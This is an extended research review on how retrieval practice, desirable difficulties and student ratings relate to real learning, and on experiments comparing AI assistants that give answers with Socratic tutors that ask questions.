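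### Recalling instead of rereading

*Retrieval practice* means recalling something instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, with no feedback on what they had missed.

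Students tested after five minutes remembered 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had practiced recalling. But students tested after two days remembered more of the passage they had practiced recalling, 68% compared with 54%. After a week, the figures were 56% and 42%.

In a second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage in one of three ways, then predicted how well they would remember it in a week.

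| | Read in all four periods | Read in three, recalled in one | Read in one, recalled in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times through the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Predicted memory (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Recalled after five minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Recalled after a week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

The students who only reread the passage remembered the least, although they had expected to remember the most. Their predictions were less than a point higher than the other groups' on a seven-point scale, but a student who chose a study method by these predictions would have chosen the worst one. Most of the benefit came from recalling the passage once. The five-point difference in memory scores between one recall and three could be due to chance.

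The recall periods in this experiment lasted ten minutes and the reading periods five, so students who had more recall periods also spent longer on the passage. The extra time can't fully explain the result, because the first experiment gave both methods equal time and found a similar pattern.

Rereading exposed students to the whole passage, while recall exposed them only to what they could remember, about 70% of it, so seeing the material again doesn't explain the benefit of recall. Roediger and Karpicke discuss several other explanations, including that recalling something may create more routes back to the memory, or may simply be practice at what the final test requires. If it is mostly practice, the benefit might be smaller on a different kind of test. The final test was the same as the practice, so the experiments don't show that recalling an idea helps someone apply it to a new problem.

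An assistant could use retrieval practice by explaining the margin of error on Monday and asking the student to explain it back on Wednesday. The student might find this as annoying as a Socratic question, even though the assistant has already given the answer.

### Spacing, interleaving and generation

Roediger and Karpicke compare their results with those for *spacing*, which means spreading study over time. People do better on an immediate test if they study something repeatedly in one sitting, but better on a delayed test if they spread out the same study. In Bjork and Bjork's theory, forgetting between sessions makes the next session more useful. An assistant can't provide this spacing within a single conversation, however good its questions are. It would have to return to the topic days later.

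*Interleaving* means mixing different kinds of problem instead of practising one kind at a time. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, describe the same reversal with interleaving. Students do worse on a mixed set of mathematics problems than on a set of one kind, but better on a later test, and researchers have found the benefit over a whole semester too. A likely reason is that after ten margin-of-error problems in a row, a student knows which formula to use before reading the eleventh. Mixed practice makes students choose the method themselves, as they must in an exam.

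*Generation* means producing an answer, or part of one, before seeing it. A Socratic question prompts students to do this. Students may judge generation, like other desirable difficulties, by how well they perform at the time. Kornell and Hausman report that learners often rate these difficulties as counterproductive because their short-term performance suffers.

### Learning more and feeling it less

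Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested something close to the choice between answering and asking. For two classes late in the term, they randomly split students in introductory physics courses at Harvard between two rooms. In one room, an instructor solved example problems as fluently as possible while students listened and filled in the answers on a handout. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups while an instructor walked around asking questions and helping, and then saw the same solutions as the lecture group. The groups swapped methods for the second class, so all 149 students experienced both.

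At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test, written by a researcher who hadn't seen the teaching materials. Students who had tried the problems first scored 0.46 SD higher, which puts their average student above about 68% of the lecture group, but they rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. Students also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes taught that way.

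The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, even though the instructor had given a full solution to every problem.

This is the strongest evidence here that people can prefer being told something to working it out, even when working it out teaches them more. But the test came straight after the class, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage lasted. Students in the active class also attempted each problem, discussed it in groups and got help from an instructor, and any of these could have produced the gain. The pattern also differs from the one for retrieval practice, where the harder method gave worse results at first. The physics students in the active class had already learned more when they reported learning less,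 but they hadn't yet taken the test that showed it.

Other studies have found a smaller gap or none. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The finding in its title suggests that students may be objecting partly to how an instructor runs the activities. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes*, found that a hands-on statistics workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence than a conventional version, but not with greater satisfaction, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

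In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, enjoyed them more and wanted more courses taught that way. These students already had degrees and at least a year of medical school, which the researchers suggest may have made them better judges of their own learning.

Explaining the purpose of the difficulty may also help. Near the start of a later physics course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk about why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning's effectiveness had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. There was no comparison group, so some students' views might have improved without the talk.

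### Why ease feels like learning

People can't observe what they will remember next week, so they have to judge from clues available now. One clue is *fluency*, or how easily they take something in. It is often a reasonable clue, since people find familiar subjects easier to follow. But it misleads them when the ease comes from something other than their own knowledge, such as a lecturer's delivery or a text still in front of them. A passage about sea otters is very easy to read after fourteen readings, but that is poor evidence that the reader could write it out from memory.

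Deslauriers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of one of two lecturers. One was fluent, and the other avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. People who watched the fluent lecturer expected to remember more, but the two groups recalled the same amount.

In the physics classes, students who agreed that the instructor was effective reported learning about half a standard deviation more than those who didn't. After controlling for this rating, the researchers found no significant difference between the types of class in how much students felt they had learned. In further interviews, students mostly took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. This fits the fluency explanation, but both ratings came from the same short survey, so a student in a good mood might have given higher marks for everything.

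Trying a problem shows people what they can't do, so they may feel worse afterwards partly because they are better informed. Judging their own learning is harder for beginners, who need some knowledge of physics to recognise that they understand it poorly. Students who started the course knowing more had a feeling of learning that matched their test scores better. If the same is true of people who use AI assistants, those with the most to learn may give the least informative ratings. Assistants' answers also tend to be clear, organised and smooth, which could make people overestimate how much they learn from them.

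### What student ratings reward

Many universities use student ratings to help decide which teachers to promote, which is roughly similar to training an assistant on user approval. But students rate a teacher after a whole term, so they have far more evidence than someone rating a single reply.

These ratings are hard to test because good students may choose good teachers, and lenient teachers may give high marks. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, largely avoided both problems by using records from the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students to professors at random and required them to take later courses that built on the introductory ones. All introductory calculus students took the same exam, and each professor marked one question for all students. Carrell and West predicted students' marks from their backgrounds and credited each professor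 with the average difference between actual and predicted marks. They did this for both the calculus course and the later courses.

Professors who raised marks in calculus got higher ratings, but those who raised marks in the later courses got lower ones. Professors' rank in the ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank for raising calculus marks and −0.31 with their rank for raising later marks. The professor who ranked last for later marks came sixth in the ratings. Students of less experienced professors did better on the calculus exam and worse in the later courses. Carrell and West speculate that these professors may have taught more narrowly to the exam, which all professors saw in advance.

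*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where students of economics, management and law also had randomly assigned teachers. Teachers whose effect on later grades was one standard deviation better had ratings of overall teaching quality about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile.

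Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which good teachers demand more effort, and students base their ratings on their experience so far. Ratings of a Socratic question would not reflect its later benefit for the same reason. Two other findings support the model. Classes with more high-ability students gave ratings closer to the teacher's measured effectiveness, perhaps because those students find the effort easier. Students also rated professors lower on cold or rainy days, although the weather that day couldn't have changed the teaching over the term.

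The effect on learning is small, however. At the Air Force Academy, a professor who was one SD better at preparing students for later courses raised their marks in those courses by only 0.05 SD. Professors' ratings had a correlation of −0.31 with this ability, so choosing professors rated one SD above average would lower later marks by about 0.016 SD (0.31 × 0.05), too little for a student to notice. But these professors all taught the same syllabus for the same exam, which limited how much they could differ. An assistant that always answers and one that often asks questions could differ much more, as the two physics classes did.

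Researchers also disagree about whether teaching that raises exam scores is bad for later learning. In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues studied students randomly assigned to instructors in a wide range of subjects. Instructors who raised their students' scores on the common final exam also raised those students' grades in the next course. If this is more typical than Carrell and West's Air Force result, exam scores are a better guide to lasting learning than that result suggests.

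Many more studies compare ratings and learning within a single course. A well-known 1981 analysis put the average correlation at 0.43, which would make ratings a moderately good guide to learning. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argue in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that small studies and selective publication produced this figure. Many of the studies compared fewer than ten sections of a course. A correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five sections, but only about 0.2 with 100. So if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will report very high correlations.

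Across 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23 between students' ratings and their learning, which fell to 0.12 after correcting for this problem. In the studies that accounted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected figure was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.07. So ratings seem to contain very little information about how much students learned, rather than being reliably wrong. Training an assistant on ratings like these wouldn't necessarily make it teach worse, but would push it towards whatever else students like.

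Students seem to like easier courses. *Exploring the personal and professional factors associated with student evaluations* reports that on the website RateMyProfessors, each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale went with a rating for teaching quality that was nearly half a point lower. Some courses rated as difficult may deserve their lower ratings, since students may call a course difficult when it is unclear or unfair.

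Kornell and Hausman suspect that the low-rated but effective teachers at the academy and Bocconi created desirable difficulties, for example by giving frequent quizzes or making students struggle with concepts in class. They call this a hypothesis because the two studies didn't record what the teachers did. It is also unknown whether those teachers asked more questions than their colleagues.

### Difficulties that don't help

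The disfluent lecturer in the video made people work harder, but they didn't remember any more. Kornell and Hausman cite badly organised lectures as another difficulty that is unlikely to help anyone. Even a well-chosen problem can waste a learner's time if they don't know enough to make progress on it.

*Cognitive load theory* explains why. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once. Beginners who have to solve a problem on their own may use so much of that capacity searching for a solution that they have little left for learning the method. They often learn more from a *worked example*, which is a problem with each step of its solution shown. For the poll, an assistant could explain that the margin of error in percentage points is about 100 divided by the square root of the sample size. A sample of 100 gives 100/10, or 10 points, and a sample of 400 gives 100/20, or 5 points.

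Worked examples can lose their advantage as people learn, because support that helps a beginner can become redundant or even harmful for someone more advanced. This is called the *expertise reversal effect*. For example, a student who already knows a formula gains little from reading it again and would do better to use it. Brcic and Frljic cite research on this effect and a 2006 paper by Kirschner and colleagues to argue that teachers should withdraw support as students improve. Designers of tutoring software call the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*.

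Research on *productive failure*, in which students try a hard problem before learning how to solve it, seems to contradict the advice about beginners. Many of the students' ideas are wrong, but Brcic and Frljic put the average benefit at 0.36 SD, which means the average student scores higher than about 64% of the comparison group. When teachers follow the intended design closely, the benefit is about 0.58 SD, and the average student scores higher than about 72%. Researchers didn't randomly assign how closely teachers followed the design, though, so the lessons that followed it closely may have had other advantages, such as more skilled teachers.

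The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Studies of productive failure compare giving students a problem before the explanation with giving it afterwards, so the students get the explanation either way. Studies of worked examples compare reading solutions with having to find them. A beginner could therefore benefit from a short attempt followed by a worked example, which is the order Brcic and Frljic recommend. The active physics classes used a similar order, with a full solution after each attempt. None of this research supports an assistant that keeps questioning a beginner and never explains.

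### Testing whether a difficulty is desirable

Only a later unaided test can show for certain whether a difficulty was desirable. An assistant can't wait for that test before deciding whether to ask a question, but the experiments suggest what to check in advance:

- Will the person need to do this without help later?
- Does the question make them practise that skill, and not just spend more time?
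- Do they know enough to make a serious attempt?
- If they get it wrong, will they find out the right answer?

If any of these checks fails, a direct answer or a worked example is probably better. The third check rules out hopeless attempts, but success need not be certain. Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70% of a passage on their first try, and the researchers suspected that tests work best when people can do fairly well on them. The last check matters more when the person has never seen the answer than when they are recalling a text they have just read, as those students were. They benefited without any correction.

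An assistant may not know whether it is talking to the student with an exam next week or the campaign worker on a deadline. Either might complain that the question is annoying, so the assistant can learn more from the content of the reply than from a complaint. A student who guesses 200 has made an attempt the assistant can build on, while one who asks what a margin of error is needs an explanation first.

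## Experiments that give people AI answers and then remove the AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some had an AI assistant at first, and then everyone worked without one.

### Fractions and reading

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which started with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and got harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem's solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the right answer at once. The sidebar disappeared for the last three problems, which were the same for both groups. People knew the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. They could skip any problem. Since pay didn't depend on the answers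 and mistakes carried no penalty, the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated this with 667 people. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college admissions test. The AI was available for five questions and then removed for three. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

| Last three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
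|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in the repeat experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The other five differences are statistically significant.

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without the AI and only 6 of the 191 who had it, so the group without the AI lost far more of its weakest members. If everyone dropped would have solved none of the last three problems, the full group that had the AI would have scored about 55% on them and the other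 group 54%, leaving almost no gap. That is the worst case, but people who can't solve 3 problems out of 12 probably wouldn't have done much better.

In the repeat, everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group. People without the AI also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, which was removed at the same point as the AI. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD. A gap of 0.20 SD means the average person in the AI group did better than about 42% of the other group. A similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% in the AI group against 85% in the other). The repeat gives the better estimate for fractions. For reading, the gap was 0.42 SD, and it stayed significant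 when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

In all three experiments, the AI group's extra skipping was about half as large as its shortfall in problems solved. In the reading experiment, its solve rate was 13 points lower and its skip rate 7 points higher. So people may have lost interest as much as ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can manage. They didn't test either explanation. People may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through a task that paid the same either way. The second sidebar only partly deals with this, because losing three solutions you've already seen matters much less than losing GPT-5.

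### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the repeat experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (other group) | – | 77% | 7% |

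The decline was mostly among people who took answers directly, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without the AI. The groups had scored similarly on the easy problems at the start. This may mean that taking answers caused the decline and asking for hints did no harm.

But people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't causal. Those who said they never used it had much the same experience as the group without it, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher, which the AI can't have caused. More likely, keen or able people chose to work alone, and the difference didn't show on three easy problems. People who took answers may likewise have been less motivated to begin with, which would explain part of their low score. To separate the effect of taking answers from differences in motivation, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to get hints or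 answers.

### Programming, presentations and history texts

Most adults have met fractions and reading questions before. Three other experiments had people learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, had business students in Brazil spend two weeks preparing a short presentation about AI, with or without ChatGPT. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, had 14- and 15-year-olds in England study two history texts, using a chatbot for one and taking notes on the other. (A second group used the chatbot for one text and combined it with notes for the other.)

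| | People compared | Delay before the test | Alternative to AI | Effect of AI on unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | None | Web search and instructions | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | 85 | 45 days | Ordinary study | −0.68 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | 184 | 3 days | Taking notes | −0.44 SD (facts), −0.38 SD (comprehension), −0.21 SD (free recall) |

The figures for the history texts use the spread of the differences between each pupil's two scores, so they aren't quite comparable with the others.

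Shen and Tamkin gave some programmers an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution to both tasks. These programmers scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with the AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap.) The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without the AI had more errors of their own to fix, typically three instead of one. Some came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several functions at once, which people had to learn before they could continue.

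Nine programmers pasted the AI's code and nine others typed it out by hand. Typing took about as long as working without the AI, but it didn't noticeably raise quiz scores compared with pasting. This friction was unproductive because the extra effort went into typing rather than understanding Trio.

Programmers who asked the AI for concepts or explanations scored much higher than those who left the coding or debugging to it. The researchers identified six patterns of use, with average scores of 65–86% for the three better ones and 24–39% for the others. But each pattern had only two to seven people, and they too had chosen how to work. The physics students at Harvard had misjudged which class taught them more, but programmers with the AI correctly reported learning less than those without it, so ease doesn't always mislead people about how much they have learned.

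Keeping a comparison group away from AI can be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use it did so anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to a platform where they could record screens. Barcaui told students in the comparison group not to use AI but didn't check. If some of them used it to prepare, the experiment probably understates the difference between the groups.

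Barcaui's experiment is valuable because it has the longest delay before the test, but it also has the most problems. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, so many questions covered topics the student had at most heard about in classmates' presentations. It isn't obvious why using ChatGPT for one topic would harm memory of the others. Of the 120 students who started, 35 never took the test. Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but there was no test straight after studying, so that group may have learned less to begin with.

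The ChatGPT group reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for this reduced the score gap from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, so less study could explain a good part of the result. However, the published figures for study time are inconsistent. The averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 11, but the paper gives 4.92.

In the schools experiment, nobody studied a text by reading alone, so although taking notes worked better than using the chatbot, the chatbot may still have been better than just reading. Pupils who combined the two did only slightly better than with the chatbot alone (0.13 SD on facts and 0.14 SD on comprehension), perhaps because about a quarter of them copied most of their notes from it. Pupils also often asked the chatbot about things the texts didn't cover, such as Nelson Mandela's life, and the test didn't measure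 what they learned that way.

More pupils preferred the chatbot (42%) than preferred taking notes (27%), and on average they thought the chatbot had helped them more. That fits the critics' view that people like whatever feels easy. But many pupils were willing to make some effort when they also had help. In the group that tried the chatbot with and without notes, half preferred to take notes as well and only 16% preferred the chatbot alone.

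In an earlier study, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort but reasoned in less depth. The study assessed the recommendations students made from their research, so it measured performance more than learning. Later experiments in Melumad (2025), *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, supported a similar conclusion.

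### Experiments that found no harm

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* did not find a loss in an experiment where 50 undergraduates wrote essays with or without a language model. On an essay written without it 14 days later, the group that had used the model scored slightly higher, 6.50 against 6.23. The margin of error runs from an advantage of 1.6 points to a disadvantage of 1.1, which is nearly half a standard deviation by a rough calculation. The result is therefore compatible with no harm, but also with harm as large as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

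There is also good reason to expect a smaller effect on essays. Undergraduates have written essays for years, so they lose little by missing one practice session, while a programmer who has never seen Trio has to learn it from scratch. But the kind of task can't be the whole explanation. Barcaui cites a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues that found no significant difference in programming performance between students who had help from ChatGPT and students who worked alone.

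Shen and Tamkin cite research in which consultants without technical training did data science tasks better with AI but lost that advantage when the AI was removed. This would disappoint an employer who hoped the AI would train them, but it isn't evidence that their own skills declined. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes later unaided ability in controlled experiments as "flat or reduced", and says it varies greatly with how people interact with the AI. The paper does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

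### Missed practice, lost skill and who is to blame

Most of these experiments measure missed practice. The programmers started out knowing nothing about Trio, so those with the AI probably still knew more at the end than at the beginning, though less than they could have. Only Liu and colleagues' experiments come close to testing whether people lose a skill they already have. In the repeat, people who took answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the easy problems at the start, while the group without the AI scored 1 point higher. But two of the three final problems took several steps and the easy ones took only one, so a lower score doesn't show that anyone became worse at fractions. One final problem was also identical to a practice problem, which gave an advantage to people who had worked through it themselves.

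The test came moments after the AI disappeared, so it can't separate learning from temporary effects such as annoyance. A delay could change the result in either direction. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, the study method that looked better after five minutes was worse after two days. Barcaui found a gap after a longer delay, as did Kreijkes and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the whole pattern is temporary, but those studies used different tasks.

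The experiments support the critics' third step, that users do less of the thinking themselves. Most people who could get answers to fraction problems directly took them, and programmers with the AI spent much less time actively coding. The experiments also support the fourth step insofar as they show that people learn less when answers replace practice. They provide almost no evidence about whether approval training is to blame, because nobody compared assistants trained in different ways. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solutions. This set-up is fairly realistic, since an ordinary chatbot will also work out 5/6 − 1/3 for anyone who asks, but a model trained only to get sums right, without user ratings, would do the same.

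The comparison groups had no AI, rather than an AI that asked questions, so the experiments can't show that questions would have prevented the loss. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a Socratic assistant would help. They see the results for people who asked for hints as a reason to find out. A school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a more restrained tutor did less harm, is another reason. But Liu and colleagues also expect such tools to be "band-aids", because anyone tempted could still use an assistant that gives answers.

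### When offloading does no harm

A lower score on an unaided test matters only if the person will need the skill, either to work without the AI or to judge its output. For example, few people worry that adults with calculators have become slow at long division.

Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that fractions and reading comprehension are prerequisites, so someone who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even if a calculator could do every fraction for them. This is a strong argument about children, but their experiments tested people recruited from an online research platform. Most of them had presumably finished school, so many had already used fractions to learn algebra.

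Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to supervise code that an AI has written. They left out writing code because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) adds that junior developers still need to learn to code, because writing precise instructions for an AI requires a deep understanding of code.

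The disagreement is mostly about how much people need to understand to supervise AI. A campaign worker who asks an AI how many people to survey doesn't need to know the formula, but should notice that an answer of 40 is far too low. As AI gets better at finding its own mistakes, people may need less knowledge to use it safely, though they will still have to know what they want. These experiments can't settle the question because they measure how much people learned, not how much they would later need to know.

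The time people save matters too. If Barcaui's study times are right, the ChatGPT group saved 2.6 hours each and scored 11 percentage points lower. A student who spent those hours on a more important course could reasonably be happy with that. The programmers who used the AI gained less, finishing only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the four who handed all the coding to the AI took 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for those without it, and they averaged 39% on the quiz.

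Some missed skills are also easier to make up for than others. A programmer who skips learning Trio can learn it in the week they need it. A child who has an assistant do their fractions may find several years of mathematics harder, and is unlikely to foresee that when asking for the answer.

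## Experiments that compare explaining with questioning

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) ran an experiment with 400 American adults to test whether an AI tutor teaches people more by asking questions than by explaining. They registered their predictions in advance, expecting the questions to take much longer and teach nothing extra.

### Four kinds of feedback

Everyone first tried to write an equation for a rectangular enclosure beside a river. Only people who got it wrong went on to three practice problems about fences. In the first, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

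The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, and everyone had to attempt each problem before getting help. The first group then saw only the correct equation. The second also saw a general explanation and a diagram. The third saw all of this plus two or three sentences, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, about the person's own mistake. The fourth entered a chat in which the same model withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. If someone still hadn't found the equation after six replies, the model gave it to them and explained it.

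One participant answered the daycare problem with *x* + 2*y* = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be if there were no gate, and the participant correctly wrote 2*x* + 2*y*. But when the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant left out the whole side again. This showed that the participant thought a side with a gate needed no fence. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet of it, and the participant replied, "Oh, it'd be 2x+2y-10=500".

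The tutor got people to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. People had to think less for some of these corrections than for others. In its last question in the daycare chat, the tutor also asked how to write the side's length "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening", which gave away most of the answer.

Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as one about a fence with two gates. Another had a side that needed no fence, like the river problem, and the last combined several complications.

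| | Correct answer only | General explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder practice problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Side without a fence | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Several complications | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| "Frustrating" (1 to 6) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| "Prepared me well" (1 to 6) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
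| "Feedback was helpful" (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

On the harder practice problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD above the average of the two groups that got explanations, so its average member did better than about 59% of the people in those groups. It had no significant advantage on the other two questions.

People who had talked to the tutor reported a perceived cost 0.38 SD lower, although the researchers had also predicted that the extra time and effort would raise it. They were less frustrated (0.39 SD) and more interested (0.38 SD), and their judgements of learning were 0.52 SD higher. The reduction in perceived cost was largest for people who knew little to begin with, even though the researchers had worried that questions would frustrate them.

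### A small gain for twice the time

The learning result is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and its confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly half a standard deviation. It also depends heavily on the poor scores of the group with personalised explanations. Compared with the general explanation alone, the Socratic tutor's lead was six points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group.

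The tutoring also took nearly twice as long, 13 minutes compared with about seven for the other groups. In 13 minutes, those groups could have done nearly six problems instead of three, and the extra practice might have taught them as much as the questions did, or more. Asher and colleagues predict that questions would still teach more to people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they had no group that practised for the same length of time. They also gave the test straight after the session, so the experiment didn't measure whether any of the gain lasted.

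If the extra minutes taught people little, they overestimated how much they had learned. The personalised explanations show this problem more clearly. People who got them rated the feedback 0.6 points more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer, but scored just one percentage point higher on the harder practice problems. Training a tutor on these ratings would have taught it to write personalised explanations, with almost no benefit to learning.

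### What the ratings mean for the first step

These ratings count against the first step of the critics' case, since people rated a session full of questions as more helpful and less frustrating than one that simply explained the answer. They seem to have valued the questions more than the explanation at the time. If so, ordinary ratings would favour asking.

But the critics are mostly concerned with someone who types a request and gets a question back. The participants in this experiment hadn't requested anything. They had submitted an answer and were waiting to hear whether it was right. They were also being paid for the whole session, so the questions weren't keeping them from something else.

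The tutor was also chatty and encouraging, and it was instructed to congratulate people enthusiastically when they got the equation right, whereas the explanations were just text on a page. People may have liked the tutor partly for its praise or conversation rather than its questions, and a cheerful chatbot that explained things might have done equally well.

Finally, each person saw only one kind of feedback. People who had tried both might have preferred the explanations, just as the Harvard physics students preferred the lectures.

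### Preferring one chatbot and crediting the other

In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) asked 41 university instructors to spend about ten minutes with each of two chatbots, discussing a teaching problem of their own. The Socratic chatbot asked about the problem and its causes before suggesting anything. The other, which the researchers call narrative, gave long lists of suggestions.

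One instructor's students kept confusing the overall benefit that utilitarians care about with economic benefit. The narrative chatbot immediately listed seven strategies, including case studies and quizzes. The Socratic chatbot asked three questions before suggesting a quiz, and the first was about a peer review process the instructor hadn't mentioned in the conversation.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the instructors which chatbot they preferred and what they had learned that they would use in their next class. They worked out which chatbot each instructor credited with that learning.

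| | Credited narrative | Credited Socratic | Both or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred narrative (21) | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Preferred Socratic (13) | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Both or unsure (7) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

For 16 of the 41 instructors (39%), the chatbot preference matched their answer about which chatbot had taught them something. With these totals, about 34% would match by chance, so preference was almost no guide to which chatbot instructors thought they had learned from. Training on these preferences would have moved a chatbot towards giving lists, although more instructors said they had learned from the questions.

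The numbers are small, though, so the narrative chatbot's lead in preference (21 to 13) and the Socratic one's lead in credit (18 to 13) could both be due to chance. The learning was also self-reported. The two chatbots ran on different models, the Socratic one on a version of Llama 2 and the narrative one on ChatGPT, so some instructors may just have preferred the better model.

When the instructors rated each chatbot separately, they gave the two about the same scores for clarity, tone, validation and how well it prompted reflection. The narrative version scored higher only on how practical its advice was. Instructors with at least three years of experience mostly preferred it on that measure, while newer ones had no clear preference. An experienced teacher may reasonably want to skim a list for ideas they haven't tried. But one instructor in their first year also said of the Socratic version,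 "I just want it to give me the solution".

### Less overconfidence at no clear cost in satisfaction

People might like an assistant less if its questions show them what they don't know. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three designs meant to make people think. One asked users to explain its answer back in their own words, another presented counterarguments, and the third gave hints instead of solutions. The researchers randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of the four chatbots. Each person used their chatbot to understand an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

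On the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but their explanations scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher marked them. People who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36, though the difference in scores was not quite statistically significant. On the puzzle, the hints group scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than the ordinary chatbot's users, who averaged 1.40 out of 4. That effect is very large, but people were tested on the puzzle they had just worked on with the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that they could solve another one alone.

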